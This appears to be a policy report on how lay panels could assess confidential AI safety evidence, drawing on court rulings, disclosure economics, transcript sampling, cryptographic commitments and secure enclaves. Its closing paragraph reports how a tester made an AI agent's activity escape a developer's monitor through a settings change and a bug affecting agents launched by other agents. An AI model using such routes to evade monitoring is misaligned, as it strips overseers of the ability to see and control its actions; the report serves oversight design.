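Each company could also redact or anonymise any nonpublic information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and says that companies removed "interesting pieces of color" without any note in the text. Each company could leave the project silently and for any reason until it had approved the use of its nonpublic information.

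The silent exit is the more serious of the two for a panel. If five companies join a review and the one with the worst results leaves, the report on the other four could be entirely true and still give a panel too favourable a view of the industry. Readers of METR's report cannot tell whether anything like this happened. Publishing the list of companies that joined at the start would solve the problem, although some might then refuse to join.

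METR also said that, because its work depends on good relations with the companies, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It said it sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Cutting weak claims is good practice, but an evaluator that needs a company's permission for future work may judge more claims to be weak than one that doesn't.

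Few evaluators explain the terms of their access as openly as METR does. A panel should require a statement like METR's with every evaluator's summary, because members can judge a conflict of interest much more easily than they can judge a test of an AI agent.

### Whose word is enough for which claim

A panel doesn't need the same assurance for every fact. The table applies these lessons to the virus example, as an illustration.

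| Claim | Whose word would probably be enough |
|---|---|
| The trial with 80 novices took place in March, on the version now up for release. | The developer's, if a named person who ran the trial signs it. An outsider could easily check it later. |
| The blacked-out words only name the three laboratory steps. | That of an evaluator whom the developer admitted, if the evaluator has read the full text and published the terms of access. |
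| The filter that was on during the trial will stay on for every customer. | Nobody's, if it is given only once. The company can promise this, but somebody has to keep checking. |
| No unpublished trial gave a worse result. | That of an evaluator who is answerable to someone else and can search the company's records freely. |
| The hidden trial, the only evidence for the claim, supports release. | That of an evaluator answerable to someone else, and preferably two who worked separately. |

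A developer's word is also fairly good evidence when it counts against the developer. If a company says that its model helped novices, the panel can usually believe the report without an auditor, because the company has little reason to invent bad news.

The claim that no worse result exists is the hardest to support. An evaluator can confirm that a trial happened by reading one file, but would have to search everywhere records might be to confirm that there were no others. Omissions of this kind occurred despite the signatures in the Page case, and no audit of AI can yet rule out that a company has deliberately hidden a result. A panel that relies on such a claim could make its approval lapse if an undisclosed trial comes to light. The company would then risk losing permission to sell the model, which would cost it far more than a $1 million fine.

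## What do courts require when the people deciding see only part of the evidence?

Courts often have to decide cases on evidence that somebody wants to keep secret, and judges must give reasons for how they handle it. Those reasons are useful for designing a citizen panel because the jury is the legal body most like one. Jurors are ordinary people, picked at random, who decide serious matters on evidence that officials and experts have prepared.

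A citizen panel would differ greatly from a jury, though. A jury decides whether somebody did a particular thing, and its verdict binds. An advisory panel would only make a recommendation, which an official or a company could ignore. A binding panel would decide whether a company could release a model. Both kinds of panel would judge a future risk instead of a past act, usually without a judge to rule on what they may hear. Most courtroom rules therefore have no legal force over a panel. Five of them still make good design rules, and two other rulings would bind an official American panel that could keep a product off the market.

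### Let a challenger open the originals

OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 coding tasks produced far more records than a panel could read. American federal courts handle evidence in such bulk under *Rule 1006. Summaries to Prove Content*, which lets a judge admit a summary, chart or calculation when the original writings, recordings or photographs are too voluminous to examine conveniently in court. The side offering the summary must make the originals or copies available to the other parties at a reasonable time and place, and the judge can order that side to bring them to court.

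The rule took its present form in December 2024, in a change meant to correct misperceptions about how it works, according to the drafting committee's note to *Summaries to Prove Content*. The new text makes clear that a summary counts as evidence whether or not the originals are also before the jury. Jurors may therefore rely on figures they have not checked, provided that an opponent with every reason to look for mistakes has had the chance to check them. No opponent had that chance with the FBI's surveillance applications, and their errors went unnoticed for years.

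In a panel, a challenger would take the opponent's role. This would be a person or office that tests the company's case on the public's behalf. OpenAI's summary would meet the standard if the challenger could pick any of the 54,218 tasks and read its log. Courts also require the originals to be admissible, so a lawyer cannot use a summary to bring in material that the jury could not have heard directly. Likewise, a panel that had rejected a test because the company ran it on the wrong version of the model should ignore a chart that includes that test's results.

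Courts have separate rules for charts offered as evidence and charts that only help jurors follow an argument. Panels should ask companies to make the same distinction, because a neat diagram of a safety case can easily be mistaken for evidence that the model is safe.

Rule 1006 does not help when the challenger is also barred from seeing the originals, as with a transcript that contains a working step towards making a virus. The panel can then rely only on a trusted intermediary's account, and should give the summary less weight.

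### Question the person who ran the test

An accurate signed certificate can still give its reader very little information. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), as summarized by the Indiana Office of Court Services, prosecutors charged a man with dealing in cocaine and used three certificates to prove what the seized powder was. Analysts at a state laboratory had sworn to the certificates before a notary. They gave the weight of the bags and stated that the substance "was found to contain: Cocaine". The defendant did not know which tests the analysts had run, or how much judgement it took to interpret the results.

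The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the defendant had a right to question the analysts. The Confrontation Clause of the Sixth Amendment entitles the accused in a criminal prosecution to confront the witnesses against them. Colb (2009) explains in *The Right of Confrontation* that if the analyst will not appear, the judge must exclude the certificate.

Prosecutors then tried having someone else testify in the analyst's place. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the US Supreme Court stopped a state from presenting one analyst's written findings through a colleague, as the Court's opinion in *Smith v. Arizona* recounts. *Smith*, decided in 2024, concerned a subtler substitution. An analyst named Rast had tested suspected drugs but did not testify at the trial, and Arizona instead called a second expert who had taken no part in the testing. He went through her work "item by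 item by item", in the words of a law-review article on the case, and then gave his own opinion, which matched hers.

All nine justices set aside the Arizona court's decision to uphold the conviction. Seven joined the main reasoning, which was that if the second expert's opinion depends on Rast's findings being true, he is presenting them as true, and she is the person to question. The justices added that he could have described the laboratory's usual practices from his own knowledge, or said what would follow if certain facts were true. As the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS addresses half of the Confrontation Clause analysis on substitute expert testimony* (2024) points out, the Court left open whether Rast's records were "testimonial", meaning roughly that she made them for use in a prosecution. The Confrontation Clause covers only testimonial statements.

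Many evaluators who brief a panel will be in the second expert's position. An evaluator who read the company's logs and concluded that the model is safe is giving a personal opinion that is only as reliable as the logs. The scientist who ran the trial should therefore answer questions too. If that is impossible, the panel can ask the hypothetical question that the justices allowed: "If the results are as the company reports them, what follows?" The evaluator can answer that honestly, and members will know that nobody has tested whether the reported results are accurate.

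Some witnesses, especially employees who report on their employer, will want to stay anonymous. In *R v Davis* (2008), a criminal case in which the witnesses feared violence, the House of Lords held that hiding their identities had made the trial unfair, because the defence could not properly challenge people it could not identify. A panel can be more flexible than a criminal court, and could hear an anonymous employee if the challenger knew who the employee was. It should still give more weight to documents the employee produces than to claims that rest on the employee's honesty.

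### Rely on nothing that the other side cannot answer

In *United States v. Ali* (2008), the Fourth Circuit heard the appeal of Abu Ali, who had been tried for aiding al-Qaeda and conspiring to assassinate the American president. Prosecutors wanted to use two messages between him and an al-Qaeda member. Neither of his lawyers had security clearance, so the trial judge appointed a third lawyer who did, and she read the messages in full. Abu Ali and his other lawyers received copies that kept the dates, greetings and full substance but left out some identifying and forensic details. The jurors received the complete versions.

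Courts have used the "silent witness" procedure to show jurors secret evidence without revealing it to people in the public seats. The judge, lawyers, jurors and witness all hold copies of a secret document, and the witness answers by pointing to places in it without reading them aloud. A citizen panel could use the same method in a supervised reading session.

The appeal judges accepted that the trial judge could keep the classified details from Abu Ali, but held that he could not then give them to the jury. The government could declassify the documents, find an acceptable substitute, or do without them. The judges refused to weigh secrecy against a defendant's right to see the evidence that would convict him. They nevertheless upheld the conviction, because Abu Ali knew what the messages said, had not denied taking part in them, and had confessed to the contact. (As background, American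 law lets the government replace classified evidence with a summary if the defendant can defend himself about as well with it.)

Abu Ali's lawyers also worried that jurors would think the messages more important, and their client more dangerous, just because the documents were secret. Panel members reading a company's file in a guarded room could make a similar mistake by assuming that the file must be thorough because it is secret.

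The UK Supreme Court's *Al Rawi and others v The Security Service and others* (2011) extends the principle beyond criminal trials. Former detainees, some of them held at Guantanamo Bay, sued the British security services for complicity in their detention and mistreatment. The government had up to 250,000 relevant documents and said sorting out the sensitive ones might take three years. It asked for a "closed material procedure", in which the judge would read evidence that the claimants could not see. Security-cleared lawyers called special advocates would argue for the claimants but could not take instructions from them on the secret material.

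A majority of the court refused. The judges said only Parliament could introduce a procedure so different from a normal trial into ordinary civil claims. Parliament did so for cases that involve national security in the Justice and Security Act 2013, so the ruling no longer prevents such hearings in Britain. But the judges' reasons also apply to a panel.

Under the older British practice, neither side can use a document too sensitive to disclose. Under the closed procedure, the government could use the document and the claimants could not answer it. Lord Dyson, who gave the leading judgment, thought the procedure was also unfair because the government would know which secret documents helped it and could ask for a closed hearing on those. The claimants could hardly ask for one on documents they had never heard of. An AI company would have the same advantage if it could choose what to show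 a panel in private.

Lord Brown agreed with the result and stressed that if the government won on evidence its accusers never saw, people would go on believing the accusers. A company that won approval on secret evidence would probably face the same distrust.

Lord Clarke disagreed, and thought that a closed hearing might sometimes be the only way to do justice. The court's own example was *Carnduff v Rock* (2001), in which judges threw out a police informer's claim for payment because trying it fairly would have exposed police secrets. Lord Clarke's argument is stronger for a panel than for a court, because judges can decline to hear a case, but somebody has to decide whether the model goes on sale.

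Trade secrets are an easier problem. English courts hearing commercial disputes often set up a "confidentiality ring", a small group of people who may read a document that one or more of the parties may not. American judges use protective orders, which similarly limit who may read a document and how they may use it. Lord Dyson knew of no such case that had gone to trial with one side denied evidence that the other relied on. A panel can therefore insist that its challenger read the commercially sensitive evidence, even if the public cannot.

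### Tell the affected side what it has to answer

Some evidence must be kept from the side it affects, and British judges have had to decide how much that side must still be told. In 2005 Parliament allowed ministers to place "control orders" on people they suspected of terrorism. The strictest orders were close to house arrest. Three people under control orders appealed to the House of Lords in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009). The judge in AF's case had accepted that the essence of the government's case was in the closed material, the evidence withheld from AF, and that AF did not know what that essence was.

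The Law Lords held that a person under a control order must be told enough about the allegations to give a special advocate useful instructions. The government may withhold the details and sources. But if the case disclosed to the person consists only of general assertions, and the decision rests wholly or decisively on closed evidence, the hearing is unfair however strong that evidence is.

They took this test from the European Court of Human Rights, which had given an example a few months earlier. If the government alleges that a man attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates, he can offer an alibi without knowing who informed on him, but if it tells him only that he is involved in terrorism, he can only deny it.

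The same test separates a useful summary of safety evidence from a useless one. An outsider has no way to challenge "Our trials found no significant help to novices." A summary could instead say, "Forty novices with the model and forty without it tried three laboratory steps on a harmless substitute, and two in each group succeeded." A statistician could then point out that, with so few successes, chance might easily hide a doubling of the success rate. If the company or an intermediary could name the steps in confidence, a virologist might say they were the wrong ones to test.

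Lord Hoffmann accepted the result only because Britain had to follow the European court's decision, which he thought was wrong. In his experience, evidence that seems irrefutable to an experienced tribunal usually is. Lord Phillips had some sympathy with this, and thought that able judges could often tell when disclosure would make no difference. But he supported the strict rule because judges could not always be confident, because people resent losing to a case they never heard, and because the public should not have to take justice on trust. Lord Hoffmann's argument is weaker for a citizen panel because it depends on the tribunal's experience, and most panel members would be seeing this kind of evidence for the first time.

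The judgment also quotes Lady Hale from an earlier control-order case. She said the authorities elsewhere had found under pressure that "more can be disclosed than they first thought possible".

The rule has limits. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), the UK Supreme Court accepted closed evidence in an employment claim, where nobody's liberty was at stake.

### Close no more than necessary

The trial of Erol Incedal in London shows how far a court can narrow secrecy and how much may remain. Prosecutors charged Incedal, a law student, with preparing acts of terrorism and possessing a document useful to terrorists. They warned that they might have to drop the case if the evidence became public. The trial judge ordered the whole trial held in private, with the defendants unnamed.

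News organisations appealed. In *Guardian News and Media Ltd & Ors v E Incedal* (2014), the Court of Appeal accepted that the core of the trial had to be private, but insisted on "the minimum departure from open justice". The public could attend the swearing-in of the jury, the reading of the charges, parts of the opening remarks, the verdicts and any sentencing. The press could name the defendants. Up to ten journalists, chosen by the news organisations rather than by the ministers who wanted secrecy, could attend most of the private sessions, on condition that they published nothing until a judge had reviewed the restrictions.

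The judges also explained why this differed from the closed procedure in *Al Rawi*. A trial behind closed doors leaves the defendant's rights intact, because he still hears the whole case and can challenge it. The jurors, whom a court had picked at random, also heard the secret sessions and decided on sensitive national-security evidence that the public could not hear. The confidential panel file works the same way, with a challenger in the defendant's place.

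Lady Hale's observation also applied here. The prosecution had given the trial judge a statement that neither the defence nor the media's lawyers could see. The appeal judges thought that those lawyers could be allowed to read much of it and that the public could be given the gist. The prosecutors were receptive when the judges asked about this.

The first jury convicted Incedal of possessing a bomb-making manual but could not agree on the more serious charge, and a second jury acquitted him of it. Few people outside the courtroom know why. According to Press Gazette, Incedal argued that he had a reasonable excuse for having the manual, and the jury heard the basis for that excuse in private sessions. Although the departure from open justice was meant to be the minimum necessary, journalists heard an estimated 10 of almost 70 hours of evidence, according to The Global Legal Post's *Court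 of Appeal upholds reporting restrictions for Erol Incedal trial*.

In the review after the trial, the judge kept the restrictions. Inforrm's *Court of Appeal dismisses media's terror trial secrecy appeal* (2016) reports that the news organisations appealed again and lost. The journalists had to go to court to seek openness, whereas a panel should make the company justify continued secrecy, with each restriction ending on a fixed date unless the company can justify extending it.

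Someone other than the company must also decide which evidence is closed. In the Incedal case, ministers certified that secrecy was necessary, but the court made the decision. It would not lightly depart from a minister's view on national security. Whoever decides for the panel should defer less to a company, because the company has a product to sell.

### When the company holds the secrets

These rules all come from disputes in which the state usually held the secrets and an individual needed to see them. With frontier AI, the company holds the secrets and the public bears the risk. The whole public cannot read the secret evidence, so a panel needs a challenger to read it on the public's behalf. Judges can appoint their own expert when the parties' experts are not enough, and a panel's organisers could similarly appoint and pay a challenger. But none of these rulings gives the public a right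 to a challenger, so lawmakers or the company would have to create the post.

It also matters who loses when evidence stays hidden. A government that withholds evidence from a criminal trial weakens its own case, and if the defence needs the evidence, the judge will normally dismiss the charge. People who sue the holder of the secrets are worse off than criminal defendants. The informer lost his claim altogether, and the widows in *Reynolds* settled without the accident report.

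If a panel must be satisfied before a company may release a model, the company hurts itself by hiding a good result. If the company may release the model unless the panel finds a danger, it benefits from hiding a bad one. The choice between these defaults probably matters as much as any rule about documents.

In Abu Ali's case, American judges made prosecutors choose between disclosing evidence and doing without it. A panel cannot simply copy that rule, because a company would gladly do without a damaging test. When the hidden evidence might count against the company, the panel needs a penalty for withholding it, and the obvious one is to assume the worst that the evidence could reasonably show. The trial judge in *Reynolds* did much the same when he treated the Air Force's negligence as proved, although the Supreme Court later reversed his decision.

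A challenger who reads secret AI safety evidence on the public's behalf would have one advantage over a special advocate. Special advocates struggle mainly because the excluded person knows things that they do not, such as where he was on a certain date. The public has no such knowledge to contribute, so the challenger loses less by reading the file alone. But the challenger may lack expertise, and so should be free, unlike a special advocate, to consult outside scientists after reading the secret material, as long as the questions do not reveal it.

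Sometimes the company will be the side that can't see all the evidence, for instance when an evaluator or an employee brings evidence against it. The rules then apply as they do in court, and the company should learn enough to reply.

Strict courtroom rules could also do harm if a panel adopted them. Criminal procedure accepts that some guilty people will be acquitted to avoid convicting the innocent, but a panel has no settled view of which mistake is worse. If it refused to consider anything the public could not read, it might exclude the best evidence on the gravest risks. A reasonable compromise would let the panel rely fully on evidence that its challenger has read and give less weight to evidence that only an intermediary has seen. No criminal court would convict on the second kind, but a panel could still consider it because it is not deciding guilt.

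### What an official panel would owe the company

Two American rulings protect companies from the government, and a panel with official power would have to respect both.

*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) concerned Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that had bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, near airspace the Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for national security risks, ordered Ralls to stop building, and the president then ordered it to sell the projects. Ralls had been able to make its case to officials, but they had not told it why they thought the projects were dangerous.

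The federal appeals court in Washington held that the government had deprived Ralls of property without due process. Officials should first have told the company what they intended to do, shown it the unclassified evidence they relied on, and let it rebut that evidence. They did not have to show it anything classified, and the court did not question the president's judgement about national security.

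A panel that could order a company to withdraw a model would probably owe it the same steps. It is less certain that the panel would owe them before refusing permission for a new model, because Ralls already owned the projects it had to sell. In most cases the duty would be easy to meet, since the sensitive evidence came from the company. It would be harder to meet if the panel had relied on a rival's confidential test results, because *Ralls* exempts only classified evidence and those results are not classified.

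In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data in order to sell pesticides. It objected when the law let the agency publish some of the data and use them to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government may have to pay for them if it breaks a promise to keep them confidential. The outcome therefore depended on whether such a promise was in force when Monsanto submitted the data.

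| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No guarantee of confidentiality | Monsanto had no claim |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Disclosure or use could be a taking, which the government must pay for |
| After September 1978 | The law stated how the EPA could use and disclose the data | Monsanto had no claim, because it knew the terms |

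Lawmakers who want a panel to read companies' filings should therefore say so before the companies file them. California and Illinois already exempt their confidential filings from public-records laws, so companies could argue that showing old filings to a panel broke a promise. New York's law is safer because it gives companies notice that the state may share their filings with other government bodies. The remedy in *Monsanto* was money, so such a claim would be more likely to cost the state money than to stop the panel from reading the filings.

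Showing evidence to a panel also does less damage than publishing it. The Court explained that an owner loses a trade secret by disclosing it to people who have no duty to protect it. A secret shown to panel members who accept a legal duty of confidentiality would remain a trade secret.

AI companies might reply that the government cannot attach such conditions to selling an ordinary product. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that permission to sell raisins is not a special benefit that the government can exchange for a grower's property. But it distinguished raisins from hazardous products whose sellers must disclose health and safety information. Much would then depend on whether judges saw a frontier model as an ordinary product, like raisins, or a hazardous one, like pesticide.

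### Which rules would bind a panel

*Monsanto* would matter even to a panel with no power, because the disclosure itself harms the company, whatever the panel decides. *Ralls* applies to whoever has the power to act, so if an official blocked a release on a panel's advice, the official would probably have the duty to hear the company and would need the panel's reasons to pass on to it.

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires most outside groups that advise federal agencies to meet in public, unless the agency cites a legal ground for closing a session, such as protecting trade secrets or classified information. The Act would probably cover a lay panel set up by a federal agency, but a panel set up by a company would be bound by little more than its contract with the company.

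| Rule | Advisory panel | Official panel that can block a release |
|---|---|---|
| A challenger can open the originals behind a summary | Good model | Good model; Rule 1006 governs federal courts |
| The person who ran the test answers questions | Good model | Good model; the Confrontation Clause covers only criminal prosecutions |
| The panel relies on nothing that the challenger cannot answer | Good model | Good model for the public's side; *Ralls* gives the company part of this protection |
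| The affected side learns the gist | Good model | For the company, probably binding in America through *Ralls*, and possibly in Britain if the stakes are high enough |
| Secrecy goes no further than necessary | Partly binding in America if the panel advises a federal agency | Good model, though open-meeting laws may apply |
| The company sees the unclassified grounds and can reply | Probably binds the official who acts on the advice | Binding in America, at least for a model already on sale |
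| The government keeps promises of confidentiality or pays | Binds the American agency that shares the data | Binding in America |

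## How can a panel test evidence it cannot read in full?

A panel would have time to read only a small share of the originals, and a challenger who may open any of them still has to know which ones exist. Economists have studied how much an audience can infer from evidence it isn't shown, and their answer depends on whether the audience knows that the evidence exists.

### What a panel can infer from silence

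Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but may not lie about them, perhaps because truth-in-advertising laws forbid it. The buyer knows that the salesman has the facts. Milgrom concluded that the salesman ends up revealing everything that matters, as did Sanford Grossman, who made much the same argument at about the same time.

Suppose an AI company has tested its safeguards and scored 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, each equally likely. The panel knows that a result exists. If the company doesn't disclose it, the panel treats the company as if it had the average score of all the companies that would stay silent.

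1. If every company stayed silent, the panel would assume a score of 50. Companies with 75 or 100 would do better to publish.
2. The companies still silent would have 0, 25 or 50, which average 25, so a company with 50 would publish too.
3. That leaves 0 and 25, which average 12.5, so a company with 25 would publish.
4. Only a company with 0 gains nothing by publishing, so the panel can read silence as a 0.

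Economists call this unravelling. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers still withhold information such as earnings forecasts. In his model, the audience can't tell whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it.

Suppose 50 of 100 companies never ran the test, and their models would have scored 50 on average. The other 50 ran it, with ten companies at each score. If the companies that scored 0 or 25 stay silent, 70 companies are silent, and their average is (50 × 50 + 10 × 25 + 10 × 0) / 70, or about 39. A company that scored 25 is better off staying silent, while a company that scored 50 is better off publishing. No company has a reason to change course, so the twenty worst results stay hidden.

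Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* proves that, in general, companies can hide more when it is more plausible that they don't know their own results. If only 10 of the 100 companies had skipped the test, a silent company's expected score would be about 18 points, so only companies that scored 0 would hide their results.

If an evidence inventory shows that a silent company ran the test, the panel no longer has to average that company with the untested ones, and unravelling starts again. Milgrom acknowledged that his result needs something like this, because the buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

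With the inventory, however, a company that expects a bad score could skip the test and be treated as average. The panel therefore has to name in advance the tests it expects and treat any missing one as a failure.

Members also have limited time. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few facts, and the salesman shows the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer then assumes that every other fact is no better than the worst one shown. If a company ran 20 tests and presents five, the panel should assume that the other fifteen scored no higher than the lowest of the five. It can do this only if it knows there were 20, and it would do better to pick the five itself.

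Disclosure can also harm the company, for example by giving away a trade secret. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and publishing harms a company as much as losing 10 points would. A company with score T then gets T − 10 by publishing. If every company below T stays silent, silence is worth their average score, T/2. The two are equal when T is 20, so companies scoring below 20 stay silent. If the harm is only 2 points, the cutoff falls to 4. This is a good argument for the confidential panel file, which harms the company less than publication does.

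Evidence can also go out of date. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models people who hold accurate observations of something that keeps changing. When proving an observation's date costs money, people with fresh observations pay to prove it, while those with stale ones stay quiet. An inventory should therefore give the date of each test and the model version.

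These models assume an audience that reasons carefully about silence, but real people often don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which one player could disclose or withhold a fact. Players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A panel that sits once would get no such feedback, so its organisers should explain at the start that withheld evidence may be unfavourable.

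The models also assume that a company cares only about how it looks today. But Smith notes that managers often publish bad news, possibly to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits.

### Drawing transcripts by lot

Once members know what exists, they can check some of it. Suppose a company reports that its model refused to help in 2,000 test conversations, and gives the panel a transcript of each. In fact, the model helped in 40 of them. The panel picks 100 transcripts at random and reads them.

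If N is the number of transcripts, K the number misreported and n the number drawn, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that every transcript in the sample is an honest one. Here it is 12.6%, so the panel has an 87.4% chance of catching a misreport. A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − K/N)ⁿ, gives 86.7%. It would be exact if members put each transcript back before drawing the next.

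| Misreported, out of 2,000 | Chance that 100 draws catch at least one | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 87% | 143 (149 by the simpler formula) |
| 10 | 40% | 517 |
| 2 | 10% | 1,553 |

Sampling can therefore reveal widespread carelessness, but it will probably miss a single disastrous case. Even if all 100 sampled transcripts are accurate, the other 1,900 could plausibly include as many as 57 misreports, by the same 5% convention as the rule of three.

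The panel can improve its odds by concentrating on the riskiest transcripts. If 60 of the conversations concern the most dangerous requests, members or their challenger should read all 60 and sample from the rest. The challenger should decide which conversations belong in that group, because a company could move an unfavorable one out of it.

These figures hold only if the reader recognises every misreport they see. A reader who notices only half of them would have a 64% chance of catching at least one of the 40, instead of 87%. A lay reader can probably see that a model marked as refusing went on to give instructions, but it takes a virologist to judge whether a vague answer about cell cultures would have helped somebody make a virus. The panel also needs to decide beforehand what happens when it finds an error. Reading another few hundred transcripts would show whether the first error was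 isolated, and the company should pay for the extra work.

### Fixing the evidence before the draw

A company that learns which 100 transcripts the panel has drawn could rewrite the bad ones before handing them over. It can rule this out by publishing a hash of each transcript first. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The procedure would go like this:

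1. The company attaches a long random number to each of the 2,000 transcripts, hashes each transcript together with its number, and publishes the 2,000 hashes.
2. The organisers draw 100 transcripts in public.
3. The company hands over those transcripts and their random numbers.
4. A technician hashes them again and compares the results with the published list.

Cryptographers call the published hash a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) lists the two properties it needs. It must be binding, so that the company can't later produce a different file that matches it, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the file's contents. Hiding depends on the random number, because without it anybody could hash a likely refusal, such as "I can't help with that", and look for the result on the list.

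The order of events matters as much as the mathematics. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking how a company trained a model, has checkers choose what to inspect only after the company posts its commitments, so the company can't predict the choice.

A company can also commit to the model itself by publishing a hash of it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* uses the example of an insurer that passes an audit with one model and then serves its customers another. Anyone able to check the model in use against the audited model's hash could detect the switch. The company should publish the hash before it sees the test questions, or it could adjust the model to suit them.

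Hashes can also show that a company changed nothing in a document apart from blacking out passages. Suppose an evaluator writes a report of 50 passages. The evaluator hashes each passage with a different random number, combines the 50 hashes into one, and signs the result. If the company wants to hide passage 12, it gives the panel the other 49 passages with their random numbers, and only the hash of passage 12. A technician can then rebuild the combined hash and check it against the evaluator's signature. If the company had changed a word elsewhere or dropped a passage without saying so, the check would fail.

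A redactable signature, a cryptographic tool, would reveal the kind of unmarked cut that METR accepted in its report on four companies. It can't show whether a marked cut was justified. Someone still has to read the full text to judge that, as in METR's tests of Anthropic's redactions.

Neither technique can prove that the original set was complete. If the company deletes 300 embarrassing transcripts before it hashes the rest, every check on the rest will succeed. The best protection is to start the record earlier. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends an append-only log for a system that uses AI to assess grant applications. Users can add entries to such a log, but anyone checking it can detect later deletions or changes. An AI company could log each test this way when it begins, so an abandoned run would leave an entry with no result.

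A company could still run a test without logging it. Tests use computing power, so a challenger could compare the log with the company's records of chip use. This works only if the records are good, and Charnock and colleagues note that METR found companies differ in how thoroughly they track their internal computing.

### Testing inside a sealed computer

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If a company sees the questions on a biology test, it may train its next model on them, even by accident, and that model's score will then mean little. But an evaluator usually needs a copy of the model to run the test without showing the company the questions, and the company won't hand one over.

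A panel can test evidence it cannot read in full by using a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip signs a hash of the software running inside, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Each side sends in its files only after checking that the hash matches the software it agreed to. The enclave then runs the test, releases the agreed result, and shuts down.

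*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two early trials of software by OpenMined, a nonprofit. In one, in 2023, outside researchers studied whether the French video site Dailymotion was promoting sexually suggestive videos. They wrote their code using made-up data. Dailymotion then reviewed the code and ran it on the real data, which the researchers never saw. They found that the site's recommendations did not disproportionately favour highly suggestive videos. This trial used a secure server without an enclave.

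The 2024 trial did use one. Britain's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, tested a model supplied by Anthropic. After setup, the run took less than two hours. But the model was GPT-2, which has been public since 2019, and the biology questions were public too, so neither side had secrets to protect.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the first trial with real secrets, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2026. Two evaluators separately tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class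 AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

The trial showed that two organisations can run a test this way. It told the public nothing about whether the model is safe, because Trask and colleagues report no scores. They also admit to several weaknesses:

- Some of Google's code was proprietary and too hard to replace, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
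- Outsiders can't independently rebuild some of the enclave's software to confirm that it matches the published source.
- Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

The last of these would worry a panel most. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. In this trial, the model's developer was also the cloud provider. If a panel uses an enclave, someone other than the developer should run the machine and verify the report.

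The method's computing overhead is below 5%. Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review are now the slow part. Google's larger models would need many linked machines, which nobody has yet tried with this method.

An enclave can protect a test from the company and show which software ran, but even a perfect one can't show that the test was good or that the company sells the model that was tested. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes fixing the second problem by attaching hashes of the model and the approved test to the published result, so that users can later check that they are talking to the audited model.

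A panel could also use an enclave to query records that nobody may read. Members might ask how many of the 2,000 conversations marked as refusals contain an answer longer than 300 words, since a real refusal is usually short. A technician would write the code, both sides would approve it, and only the number would leave the enclave. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share. A person with access would still have to check some of those summaries, because METR and Redwood found that the AI analysts they used at OpenAI were often unreliable.

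### Checks that depend on people

Hashes and enclaves protect evidence that somebody has already identified. Finding out that a company asked the wrong question, or forgot to ask one, requires people who can look beyond that evidence.

| Check | What it catches | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two evaluators reporting separately | One evaluator's mistakes, bias or softened findings | Two contracts and twice the staff time | Anything the company hid from both |
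| A challenger with full access | Weak reasoning, contrary evidence and gaps in the inventory | Weeks of expert work and strict security | Records that no longer exist, and changes made after the visit |
| Questioning the developer's staff | Doubts, abandoned tests and informal decisions that nobody wrote down | A few hours per person, plus protection for those who speak frankly | Whatever staff don't know or won't say |
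| Unannounced requests | Files that somebody tidied up or wrote for the occasion | Disruption, and a duty on the company to answer quickly | Tests that left no record |

A second evaluator helps much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each misses a serious flaw 30% of the time and their misses are unrelated, both will miss it only 9% of the time. If both rely on the same company summary, the second adds little. The panel should have them choose their own samples and file their reports before they compare notes. Members can then ask about any disagreements. The two evaluations of Gemini can't be compared this way, because the evaluators used different prompts and published no scores.

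METR's three weeks at Anthropic give the best idea of what a challenger might find. Charnock and colleagues report that METR's tester could make an AI agent's activity escape monitoring fairly simply, by changing a setting so the activity no longer registered as coming from Anthropic's coding tool. The tester also found a bug that left agents unmonitored if other agents had launched them. Simple tricks for fooling the monitor worked very well. A panel could not have discovered any of this by reading Anthropic's own description of the monitor.

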